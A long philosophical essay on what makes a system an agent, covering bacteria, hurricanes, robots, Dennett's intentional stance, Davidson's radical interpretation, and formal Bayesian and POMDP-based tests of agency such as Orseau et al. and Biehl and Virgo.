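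When there is no food gradient, the bacterium keeps running and tumbling but gets nowhere in particular. Babcock and McShea expect Moreno and Mossio to deny that this is agency, because the movement isn't helping the bacterium to maintain itself. Babcock and McShea say that the bacterium has more agency than it had in the gradient, just as a beetle whose eyes are covered has more agency than one that can see where it is going. They accept that this makes agency a mixed blessing, since a bacterium that stays outside food gradients is fully an agent until it starves.

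This is hard to believe about the beetle, and their own definition of control doesn't clearly support it. They say that A controls B if and only if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B. Covering a beetle's eyes removes an influence on its brain, but it doesn't make the beetle's legs follow its brain any more reliably. Calling this a gain in self-control assumes that more outside influence means less self-control. But a driver who can see the road is under more outside influence than a blindfolded one, and has much better control of the car. A defender of the autonomy view doesn't have to accept the verdict that Babcock and McShea expect, either. A bacterium comes across new gradients by swimming aimlessly, so over a longer period this swimming may well serve self-maintenance.

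The two views differ more clearly on hurricanes. Babcock and McShea conclude that a hurricane has some agency, because the rotating mass of air directs the smaller eye and eye wall inside it. Barandiaran and colleagues don't require agents to be alive either, but on their account a hurricane would have to regulate its interaction with the ocean in a way that keeps it going. A hurricane draws energy from warm water but doesn't steer itself toward it, and in that respect it resembles the candle flame.

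### Having goals and seeming to have them

Natural selection makes all these judgments harder. Bacteria that moved toward higher concentrations of sugar left more descendants than those that didn't, so today's bacteria behave much as they would if they were trying to survive and reproduce, whether or not they are actually trying to do anything.

Biologists routinely talk as if organisms were agents, extending the goals, interests and strategies of human agents to the rest of the living world. Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) examines this habit. For example, one might explain why a rat kills a malformed pup by saying that she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. This explanation can be useful even if the rat has no such thought. Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) raises the question of whether such talk reports an objective fact, expresses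 a human bias, or serves as a valuable heuristic.

Okasha separates the claim that organisms really are agents from the advice to treat them as if they were. The advice concerns how selection shaped an organism, whereas the claim concerns what the organism does now, so it would apply equally to a bacterium assembled in a laboratory with no history of selection. Alan Grafen has argued mathematically that under many conditions selection produces organisms that behave as if they were maximising some measure of fitness. This supports treating organisms as if they were agents, but it can't establish that they are.

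A review of Okasha's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he makes "unity of purpose" a precondition for this approach, meaning that a thing must have a single overall goal, usually fitness. Organisms generally meet this condition better than genes or groups do. Where it holds, the biologist Andy Gardner thinks the approach is useful. Gardner (2019) points out that people who can't solve a logical problem in the abstract often solve it at once when it involves agents with goals, and adds that thinking this way can help biologists derive testable predictions.

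Barandiaran and colleagues make the stronger claim, since they derive an organism's norms from its present organisation rather than its ancestry. But norms from these two sources can conflict. A worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. Selection can explain the sting, because it protects a colony of close relatives, but judged by the bee's own survival, it is a mistake. A defender of the autonomy view could say that the colony is the agent, or that the bee has norms besides survival. The first reply changes what counts as the agent to avoid calling the sting a mistake, and the second needs an account of where the extra norms come from.

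### Robots

Critics often complain that these accounts exclude robots by definition, and some supporters do think that robots are unlikely to qualify. In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue that organisms must constantly counteract entropy, which includes making their own chemical components and reproducing. They conclude that machines are unlikely to develop even minimal agency of their own, and that any agency machines seem to have reflects that of the people who made them.

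Barandiaran and colleagues do not mention life in their definition of agency, and they suggest that roboticists look for self-sustaining patterns of behaviour, such as habits. But they say that a system that only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a proper model of agency, which excludes the chess program. On this view, most robots are not agents because nothing they do affects whether they continue to exist.

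The definition may even cover ordinary machines. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low. Its computer needs power, its steering needs the computer, and it gets more power only by steering to the dock. These processes depend on one another, each would eventually stop without the others, and docking keeps them all going. Taken literally, the definition seems to make the vacuum cleaner an agent, at least with respect to its dock.

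One way to exclude the vacuum cleaner is to require agents to make their own parts. That would bring the definition close to Soto and Sonnenschein's view, and it would need some reason why making one's own parts matters to acting. Barandiaran and colleagues could instead exclude it by their requirement that the system as a whole do the regulating, and not a subsystem that follows a fixed rule, such as the docking routine. But a reflex may also be such a subsystem, and they leave open what to say about reflexes. Their example of an agent is a bacterium whose steering depends on its metabolism. If a bacterium's steering did not depend on its metabolism, it would be in much the same position as the vacuum cleaner.

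### Whether these accounts admit too much

Other critics think these accounts count far too many things as agents. James DiFrisco, a theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, told Quanta Magazine that agency is a psychological concept, and that applying it to all organisms risks crediting them with a hidden self-awareness.

The risk is real, but the accounts above can avoid it. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency without mentioning awareness. They call the result minimal agency and don't expect it to fit every legitimate use of the word "agency". Babcock and McShea treat agency as a matter of degree, so a falling rock has a negligible amount and a human has a great deal.

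Neither reply helps much with systems inside other systems. Barandiaran and colleagues allow metabolic, immune, neural and social networks each to have their own norms, so one human body could contain several agents. When a fever makes someone lie down, it is unclear whether the person or the immune system has acted. Babcock and McShea have a similar difficulty with ants, since for some purposes the colony may be the agent and the ant only a part of it. They regard this vagueness as a strength, because individuality in biology also comes in degrees. Even if it does, neither account gives a way to decide which system to hold responsible for a movement.

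*Biological agency*, by DiFrisco and Gawne, argues against the claim that mechanisms and natural selection can't explain agency, and also questions whether the concept is scientifically useful. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball agrees that such a bold claim would need strong proof, but objects that DiFrisco and Gawne's criticism is too broad. Someone can hold that bacteria are agents and also that chemistry explains their agency.

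The remaining question is what the word "agent" adds. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientifically respectable account must show how agency fits among causes and that explanations need it. The second requirement is harder to meet for a single bacterium, because its sensors and flagella already explain each turn it makes. The case for needing agency is stronger across species, because a description of any one mechanism would miss what the species have in common. Pollon notes that the ability to move around has evolved many times, with different sensors and means of propulsion, and that many of these organisms still settle where their competing needs are best balanced.

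## Interpreting a system by beliefs and desires

Treating something as an agent can help predict its behaviour. Someone who knows nothing about an animal's sensors or muscles can often work out where it will go by asking what it needs and what it can detect. The philosopher Daniel Dennett built an account of belief and desire on this fact. In its boldest form, the account implies that all that is needed for a system to be an agent with beliefs and desires is that treating it as one predicts its behaviour well.

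### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines a chess player trying to predict a computer opponent's next move. The player could do this in three ways, which Dennett calls stances.

From the physical stance, the player would start from the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly take this stance when something breaks. They use it, for example, to predict that a computer won't reply if it isn't plugged in.

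From the design stance, the player would ignore the circuits and use the program. Anyone with a copy could work out the machine's move by following the instructions one by one, as long as nothing malfunctioned.

From the intentional stance, the player would predict that the machine will make the best move, given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information it has. If it has information about the player's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, a different move may be best. The player doesn't need to know anything about the program, but the prediction can fail if the program plays badly, as well as if the machine breaks down.

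Predicting a system from its design takes less work than predicting it from its physics, and predicting it from its beliefs and desires takes less still, but each step adds a way for the prediction to be wrong. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a player's best hope was to treat the machine as an intelligent opponent. The same person could still use the design stance to improve the program and the physical stance to repair the machine.

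### The beliefs and desires a system ought to have

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out the intentional strategy in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

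A system ought to believe the truths that matter to its interests and that it has had the chance to learn. It ought to want survival, food, comfort and freedom from pain, along with whatever it believes is the best way to get them. We can still attribute false beliefs and self-destructive desires to it, but each one needs a special explanation, such as a lie that the system had good reason to believe. When a prediction fails, we usually suppose that the system missed something or wanted something else before we doubt that it is rational.

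The strategy competes with attempts to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs, such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner's search for laws connecting stimuli to responses. Dennett imagines a mouse that has learned to take four steps forward and press a bar with its nose. Someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If the law linked a stimulus to bodily movements, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but Dennett expects it to take a fifth step.

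A behaviourist could reply that the mouse learned to press the bar, not to make particular movements. Dennett answers by imagining a man who is rewarded for pressing the button under the longer of two pictures and is then shown the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make equal lines look unequal. If he had learned only to pick whichever is actually longer, the illusion would not affect him. It presumably would, so we can predict his choice better from which line he believes is longer. These are thought experiments, but their predictions are hard to doubt.

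In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs to such systems yields good predictions, not that they really have beliefs. By 1981 he made the stronger claim that being reliably predictable by the intentional strategy is "all there is to being a true believer".

Dennett excludes objects when attributing beliefs and desires to them predicts nothing we didn't already know. Without this restriction, everything would seem to qualify. For example, one could say that the lectern he is speaking from stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. But we already knew the lectern would do nothing, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The rock in the pipe is excluded for the same reason.

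Lightning is harder to exclude. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and this was useful advice for protecting a water pump. Dennett doesn't try to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did, because he thinks the attempt would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling.

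### The thermostat as the minimal case

Dennett thinks that a thermostat believes, at most, that something has too much or too little of some property. In his view, it has no concept of heat or of a boiler, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to other equipment. He therefore considers it too generous to credit a thermostat with even about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on.

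Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Its makers add an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography for it to conclude that Winnipeg is cold in December. They let it choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, until practically only one interpretation of its internal states fits. Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room. He finds no single point at which it starts to represent the world, so the difference between a thermostat and a human is one of degree, though an enormous one.

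The example also answers a complaint about his account, that it makes a system's insides irrelevant. Dennett argues that nothing could be predictable in this way across a wide range of situations unless it were internally complex and closely connected to its surroundings. (The lookup table that copies a chess master is awkward for him, because its complexity is only storage.)

### Radical interpretation

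Dennett says we should attribute to a system the beliefs it ought to have. Davidson argues that an interpreter can hardly avoid doing this.

Donald Davidson asks how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language, a task he calls radical interpretation. In an example he takes from his mentor W. V. Quine, a rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai!" The interpreter can tell that the speaker holds this sentence true. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, his holding it true depends both on what it means and on what he believes. "Gavagai!" may mean that there is a rabbit if he believes he has seen one, or that there is a dog if he took the animal for a small dog. The interpreter could work out the meaning from the belief, or the belief from the meaning, but she doesn't know either. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas,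 in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, Davidson gets out of this circle by holding one of the two fixed.

The interpreter holds belief constant by assuming that the speaker believes what she would believe in his place. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Under this principle, she assumes both that the speaker reasons coherently and that he is mostly right about his surroundings. She can then check whether he accepts "Gavagai!" when rabbits are present and not otherwise.

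Davidson thinks interpretation requires charity because, if the interpreter can't find enough consistency in what someone does, there is nothing to interpret. She can still attribute mistakes, and should when what she knows about the speaker makes a mistake more likely than not.

Desire adds a third unknown. In an example from Dennett, a man is standing under a tree. This is evidence that he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. It is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Asking him helps only if he wants to tell the truth.

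The mouse on the ice shows exactly how belief and desire can offset each other. Suppose that it chooses right.

- One interpreter says that the mouse wants the cheese, and believes with probability 0.9 that it is on the right. Choosing right then has an expected utility of 0.7, and choosing left has 0.3.
- Another says that the mouse wants to avoid the cheese, scoring 1 for missing it and 0 for getting it, and believes with probability 0.9 that it is on the left. Choosing right would then lead to the cheese with probability 0.3 (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9), so its expected utility is again 0.7, and choosing left again has 0.3.

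The second interpreter has reversed both the desire and the belief, and the two reversals cancel out. Watching which way the mouse goes could never settle which interpreter is right, as long as the second one reverses the belief every time. (There are also formal proofs that behaviour alone does not fix a goal.)

The first interpretation is more charitable, because mice need food and this one may have had many trials to learn where the cheese usually is. The interpreters could also put the cheese in front of the mouse and see if it eats. If it does, the second interpreter can say that the mouse doesn't recognise the cheese, but he then has to attribute two false beliefs to it and will probably soon have to add a third.

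It is unclear how much charity an interpreter needs. Rawling asks which beliefs must be true, and whether anyone can put a number on the proportion. McGinn (1986) rejects the principle of charity in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*. He argues that if Davidson were right about charity, traditional sceptical worries, such as whether there is an external world, could not arise, which he thinks is absurd. A defender of Davidson might accept that consequence.

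To identify agents, we need only the weaker claim that behaviour can't reveal desires without some assumption about beliefs. The assumed beliefs can be false. A psychologist who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion can predict that someone will believe two equal lines differ in length, and use that false belief to work out what the person wants.

Davidson's method also starts from sentences, which mice and bacteria don't produce. He argued that a creature can't think unless it interprets another creature's speech. Some readers take him to mean only that we could never confirm that a creature without language thinks. On either reading, his method can find agents only among humans and perhaps firms, which make statements, whereas Dennett's method applies to all seven cases.

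### Is agency in the eye of the beholder?

If being an agent just means being usefully treated as one, a thermostat could be an agent to a homeowner and only a switch to an engineer. Dennett's statements have encouraged this reading. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behavior. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, where he sketches an emerging consensus that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although talk of them is indispensable in practice. Ascribing beliefs would then be only a tool, like pretending that the Earth is flat when drawing a street map.

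Dennett replies that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. Anyone can also adopt the methods of astrology, but astrological predictions come true only by luck or because they are vague.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett explains further what makes the stance work. He prints several frames of 900 dots, each made from the same five black bars with an amount of random noise that varies between frames. The most direct way to transmit a frame is to send one bit per dot, 900 in all. If a shorter description exists, the frame contains a real pattern, whether or not anyone has found it. The same data written as hexadecimal digits would look random to us, but the pattern would still be there.

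The more dots are wrong, the fewer bits we save by describing the bars. Sending every dot takes 900 bits, and ten bits can specify the position of any one dot. If nine dots are wrong, listing them takes 90 bits, so "five bars, with these exceptions" is far shorter than sending every dot. If a quarter are wrong, as in two of Dennett's frames, listing all 225 would take 2,250 bits. But a more efficient code could describe the exceptions in about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern, though using them saves less than a fifth of the bits. If half the dots are wrong, no code can be expected to save anything.

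A pattern can also be real when physics can predict everything without referring to it. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a grid is on or off, and a single rule determines its next state from how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, a computer built from such cells could play chess. Dennett cites an estimate that a machine of this general kind would need about ten trillion cells. The rule predicts every cell perfectly, but someone who realises that the machine is playing chess can predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

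Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could calculate the path of every particle on Earth would have no need to credit us with beliefs, just as an engineer has no need to credit a thermostat with them. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss a real pattern if they relied on those calculations alone. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares of General Motors without seeing that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market.

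The stockbroker example shows a pattern above the level of particles, but perhaps not one that involves beliefs. The Martians could define a stock order by what it does in the market and ignore what the broker thinks. Dennett's other example is stronger. A woman answers the telephone, learns that the caller is bringing his boss home within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by following a vast number of events, including the car slowing down at an intersection miles away, which prevents a collision.

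The human can ignore the intersection because the caller wants to get home and will deal with whatever gets in his way, which is close to what Frankfurt called guidance. The human therefore needs much less information than the Martian to make the same prediction. That difference doesn't depend on how fast either can calculate, so it is a fact about the caller and not just the limits of human minds.

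Davidson's theory of action requires beliefs and desires to be causes, but a pattern in behaviour may still not seem able to cause anything. Dennett thinks that finding a predictive pattern of this kind is finding a cause. For example, a sign reading "Free Lunch" would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what people take the sign to mean predicts the crowd better than its colour does. Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if matching structures in the brain produce the pattern. Dennett responds with a second set of frames. He starts with black dots scattered loosely around five centres, then repeatedly picks a small window at random and gives every dot in it the colour that most of them already have. Fairly sharp bars emerge, although no step follows a rule for drawing them. This shows that a clear pattern in behaviour can arise without a matching one behind it, but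 it doesn't show that brains work this way. In 1981 Dennett expected some loose version of Fodor's view to prove correct.

Observers still have some freedom in how they interpret an agent. Dennett describes two people who interpret a woman called Ella differently and sometimes make different predictions about her, yet do equally well in the long run. He thinks there may be no fact about which of them is right about her beliefs. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, which suggests a milder difference, since the two scales give equivalent readings. But both of Ella's interpreters treat her as having beliefs and desires, so the observer's freedom extends to exactly what she believes, not to whether she is an agent.

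### How much gain, and compared with what

Dennett doesn't say how much better the intentional stance must predict for a system to count as having beliefs and desires, and the answer depends heavily on the alternative. The stance is a far better way to predict a thermostat than tracking its molecules, but it adds nothing to the rule "the heating comes on below 20 degrees".

Suppose that the stance has to beat the best alternative description. The clockwork toy then fails, because "it goes right" is simpler than any story about cheese and stays true when the cheese moves. The bacterium is doubtful, since "it runs for longer when sugar is increasing" does about as well as "it wants sugar". The mouse does better the more situations we consider, because a few desires can replace a long list of rules about cats, cheese and bars. A firm can do well too, if an economist can predict that it will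 raise its price when costs rise without knowing who sets the price or how. For humans, nothing else comes close. (Formal versions of the stance try to measure this advantage.)

Under this test, the mouse would apparently stop being an agent if a neuroscientist found a short program that predicted its behaviour just as well. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable for something to be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He could reply that the pattern in the mouse's behaviour is still there, but the thermostat's behaviour has a pattern too, so the thermostat would also be an agent. Dennett seems willing to accept this, given how little he thinks a thermostat believes. Others could keep the stricter test and compare the stance with the best description that exists, whether or not anyone knows it. The result would no longer depend on the observer, but there is no general procedure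 for finding the shortest description of a set of data, so a verdict that something is an agent would always be provisional.

It also matters what the observer is trying to predict. Dennett imagines one gambler who uses a simple pattern and tolerates many errors, and another who uses a complicated pattern with an error rate of only 5 per cent. Both could get rich, and which pattern is better depends on how much money mistakes cost and how much calculation each pattern takes. McAllister makes the broader point that empirical data contain many patterns. Compression alone doesn't settle which of them correspond to anything in the world. But once an investigator has specified which behaviour to predict, how accurately, and from what information, it is no longer a matter of taste whether treating the system as an agent helps.

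Even a large gain in predictive accuracy may not explain much. Dennett predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He is almost certainly right, but the prediction doesn't explain how they get the answer. He says that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and desires is assuming intelligence, and can account for that intelligence only by describing a mechanism that isn't itself intelligent. So the intentional stance may be a good way to find agents even if Dennett is wrong that being predictable in this way is all it takes to be one.

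## Calculating when an agent description fits

Dennett left open how much better the intentional stance has to predict, and which description it has to outperform. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn both questions into a calculation. They imagine an observer who records a system's inputs and outputs and compares two kinds of description. A device description specifies the system's output for each input, while an agent description gives the system's goal, from which the observer works out which outputs would achieve it.

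Some cases can be judged with almost no calculation. An agent description fits a falling stone poorly, because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is borderline, because the mechanical description, "heat when the room is below the set temperature", is about as simple as the goal description, "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that plays well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Described as a device, this network is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A purely reactive system can therefore count as an agent on this approach, and the lookup table that copies a chess master presumably counts too.

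### The formula

The observer first asks how probable the recorded outputs were, given the inputs, if the system is a device. Since she doesn't know which device it might be, she takes an average over all the devices she is considering, weighted by how plausible each one was beforehand. Call this average D. She then does the same for agents, averaging over possible goals, and gets a second number, G. Orseau and colleagues start with even odds between agents and devices, so Bayes' rule gives

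P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

To calculate G, the observer needs to know how reliably an agent pursues its goal. In the basic version, the agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over every value of ε from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore make mistakes, but each mistake makes the agent description less probable.

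The observer also chooses the weights within each average. In the most general version, a device whose description is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight, and goals get weights in the same way. Nobody can compute this version exactly because it covers every possible program, so in practice the observer has to choose a limited set of devices and goals.

### A toy case

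An example shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a system on a large, open grid makes ten moves to the right, straight toward one target.

The observer first considers a single device that picks one of the four directions at random. The probability that it would make these ten moves is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. She then considers an agent that has one of 25 equally likely goals and makes the best move 90 per cent of the time. Only one goal fits all ten moves, and it contributes 1/25 × 0.9^10, or about 0.014, to the probability of the moves. If the other goals contribute practically nothing, the moves are nearly 15,000 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description.

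Then the observer thinks of another device, "always go right". She gives it a weight of only 0.01 and leaves the other 0.99 with the random device. But the new device fits the ten moves perfectly, so D rises to about 0.01. The probability that the system is an agent falls to 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.01), or about 0.58, even though the system has done nothing new.

The result also depends on her other assumptions. If she had given "always go right" a starting weight of 0.001, the agent's probability would be 0.93. If she averaged over every level of accuracy, as Orseau and colleagues do, instead of assuming 90 per cent, the probability of ten perfect moves would fall from 0.35 to 1/11 (about 0.09), and the agent's probability would fall to 0.27.

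Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help. After twenty moves to the right, with accuracy still at 90 per cent, the probability of the agent description falls to 0.33, because only the device description predicts every move with certainty. A single detour around an obstacle would be far more informative, since "always go right" gives it a probability of zero.

### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a triangle that moves through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In this experiment, an agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. A device reacts only to what is in the cell in front of it and to its own last move. It can face 24 different situations and has four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion different devices, even before allowing for random errors.

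The experimenters chose the paths themselves. These were the results, rounded to two decimal places:

| Path | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 1.00 |
| Goes straight and turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns back towards another | 1.00 |
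| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

The clumsy path to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the direct path to the magenta one. The odds in favour of an agent are about 98,000 to 1 for the clumsy path and about 940 to 1 for the direct one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, and that this makes up for the detours. The direct path is also fairly easy to describe as a series of reactions.

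The random path shows a weakness of the method. The observer assumes that the system is either one of her agents or one of her devices, so the formula can't return the answer "neither". It favored the device description only because the devices, on average, predicted the path less badly than the agents did. A description that gave each direction a probability of one quarter at every step would have assigned the path about 20 times the probability that the device average did, and about 240 times the probability that the agent average did.

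The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues let the agent change its goal for this path, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, so changes become rarer over time. If the agent has to keep one goal throughout, the device description fits far better. Letting the goal change is reasonable, since people do change their minds halfway, but it would have been fairer to also let the devices switch from one rule to another.

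One can also question the verdict on the path that turns at walls. Orseau and colleagues admit that it is tempting to say the system wants to avoid walls, but reply that it seems to lose its agency once one has the simple rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". But avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the calculation never compared that goal with the rule. If it had, the result might well have been close, as it is for the thermostat.

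In these experiments, the formula gives the intended answers for six simple paths. It may not agree with people's judgements about anything more complicated, and Orseau and colleagues say that comparison would be worth making.

### Single choices and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues object that a system can be an agent even if its behaviour cannot be compressed. The mouse on the ice makes one choice between two sides. Suppose it goes right. A random device would have done so with probability one half. An agent that is equally likely to want either side, and that picks the side it wants 90 per cent of the time, would also have gone right with probability one half (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), so the observer learns nothing about whether the mouse is an agent. Even if she knew that the mouse, if it were an agent, would want to go right and never make mistakes, her observation would raise the probability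 that it is an agent only from one half to two thirds.

A defender of the method can answer that one move is very little evidence, so "don't know" is the correct verdict. With more trials, and with the cheese in different places, the observer will have something to compress. This seems a good answer for mice, which make many choices, but it doesn't help with a system that only ever makes one. To call such a system an agent, the defender has to appeal to what it would have done in other circumstances, and then the evidence is no longer just its behaviour.

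The other objection is that a rock can pass by luck. Suppose a rock could have had any of 1,000 sizes, and exactly one blocks the pipe. If its size is random, the probability that it blocks the pipe is 0.001. If the rock is an agent that always achieves its goal, and blocking the pipe is one of 25 equally likely goals, the probability is 0.04. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, a rock that blocks the pipe is an agent with probability 0.98.

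The defender can reply that nobody should start with even odds about a rock. If only one rock in 10,000 were an agent, the same evidence would leave a probability of about 0.4 per cent. But those odds rely on what the observer already knows about rocks, and she might have no idea what odds to start with for an unfamiliar system. The defender can also ask for more evidence. If someone widens the pipe and the rock stays the same size, the evidence will soon favour "it stays the same size" over "it wants to block the pipe". This second reply works, but it concedes a lot to Kenton and colleagues, who use that sort of change as the test of agency itself.

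### Consistency instead of prediction

A method that compares predictions also has the same problem as Dennett's version, because a mouse could stop being an agent when a neuroscientist finds a better description of it. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, avoid this by dropping the comparison. They assume we already know how the system works physically, and ask whether we can assign beliefs and a goal to its physical states without contradiction.

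They model the system as a Moore machine, which has a set of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, possibly at random, and the current state alone determines the output. Many digital controllers work this way, including simple electronic thermostats.

The beliefs and the goal come from a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a standard way to describe a decision problem under uncertainty. It has the following parts:

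- a set of hidden states that the world could be in,
- a set of actions and a set of sensor readings,
- the probability of each new hidden state and sensor reading, given the current hidden state and the action taken, and
- a reward for each combination of hidden state and action.

Someone who faces such a problem never sees the hidden state. The best she can do is keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each hidden state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and sensor reading. For each belief, the optimal policy gives the action with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

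Biehl and Virgo interpret a machine as solving a POMDP by assigning a belief ψ(m) to each of its internal states m. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- Whenever an input takes the machine from state m to state m′, the belief ψ(m′) is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from ψ(m) and taking account of the machine's output and the input.
- In each state m, the machine's output is the optimal action for the belief ψ(m).

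(The first condition does not apply to inputs that are impossible under the POMDP.) By this definition, an agent is a machine together with such an interpretation.

### A machine with two states

An invented machine with two internal states, R and L, illustrates what the definition requires. A whiff of cheese from the right puts it in state R, and a whiff from the left puts it in state L, whatever its previous state. It outputs "go right" in state R and "go left" in state L.

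In one POMDP, someone tosses a fair coin before every round to decide where to put the cheese, and the whiff comes from the correct side 90 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for going to the side with the cheese and 0 for going to the other side. After a whiff from the right, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. Earlier whiffs make no difference, because the coin has been tossed again since. We can therefore let state R stand for "the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9" and state L for "the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9". The machine always takes the better action for its belief, so both conditions hold and it counts as an agent.

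The interpretation fails for a POMDP in which the cheese never moves. Two whiffs in a row from the right should then raise the probability to about 0.988, but the machine is in state R after one whiff and after two, and a single state can't stand for both beliefs. No other assignment of beliefs to states works either, because a further whiff leaves a belief unchanged only if it is completely certain. A machine that was certain where the cheese is would have no reason to change sides.

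However, the definition requires only that the machine's beliefs be consistent, not that they be true. If the real cheese never moves, the machine still qualifies as an agent, but one that wrongly believes someone keeps tossing a coin. Biehl and Virgo point out that whether a consistent interpretation exists depends only on the machine, not on its surroundings. If we relabel the whiffs as "cold" and "warm" and the outputs as "heat" and "don't heat", the machine becomes a thermostat, and oddly, it remains an agent even after someone cuts the wire to the boiler.

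Even complete knowledge of the machine's internal states doesn't settle what it wants, either, because the same machine also solves a POMDP in which the whiff comes from the wrong side 90 per cent of the time and the reward is for avoiding the cheese. The same pair of reversals kept the two interpreters of the mouse from settling what it wanted.

Biehl and Virgo also give a richer example, based on a problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. The problem has two hidden states, and the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of the first hidden state. The machine takes one action when the number is below 0.1188 and the other action when it is higher. Unlike the two-state machine, this machine can accumulate evidence over many inputs.

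The definition requires an agent to update its beliefs exactly and act optimally. Humans do neither, at least if we credit them with the beliefs and goals they say they have. So the definition excludes the clearest examples of agents but includes a disconnected thermostat. Biehl and Virgo say they chose their assumptions for precision rather than realism, and other assumptions would lead to other notions of agency. They offer theirs as one example of a possible definition, and it seems most useful when read that way.

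### Interpreting behaviour alone

Virgo continued this work with Simon McGregor and a co-author who writes as timorl. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they return to outward behaviour, as in Dennett's account. They imagine a theorist who knows how a robot would respond to every possible sequence of inputs and wants to know which beliefs and goals would make that behaviour optimal. They take no position on whether some further condition separates true agents from systems that only behave like agents.

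The theorist describes the system's beliefs and goal together, using what McGregor and colleagues call a teleo-environment. This is an imagined environment that responds to the system's actions and may register a success at any step, though the system never sees whether it has succeeded. The goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. If no other policy would give a higher probability in the imagined environment than the system's own, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it is in that environment and wanting to succeed there, whatever its real environment is.

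The goal of succeeding at least once has a surprising effect on beliefs. In one example, a system has probably succeeded on its first step, say with probability 0.9. If it has, it is now in situation X, where action A would bring another success. If it hasn't, it is in situation Y, where only action B brings success. The system can't tell X and Y apart. An outside observer would bet on X, but the system should choose B, as if it were in Y, because in X it has already achieved its goal. Choosing A gives at least one success with probability 0.9, while choosing B guarantees it.

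So the theorist can treat the system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided that it also updates on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering. They show that the theorist can restore ordinary updating by choosing a different teleo-environment, one that allows no second success. The system acts exactly as if it were sure that it is in Y, so an observer who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour and ignored its goal would conclude that it had misjudged the odds.

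### Every system has some interpretation

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one interpretation on which it behaves optimally for some goal, so having such an interpretation does not distinguish agents from other systems.

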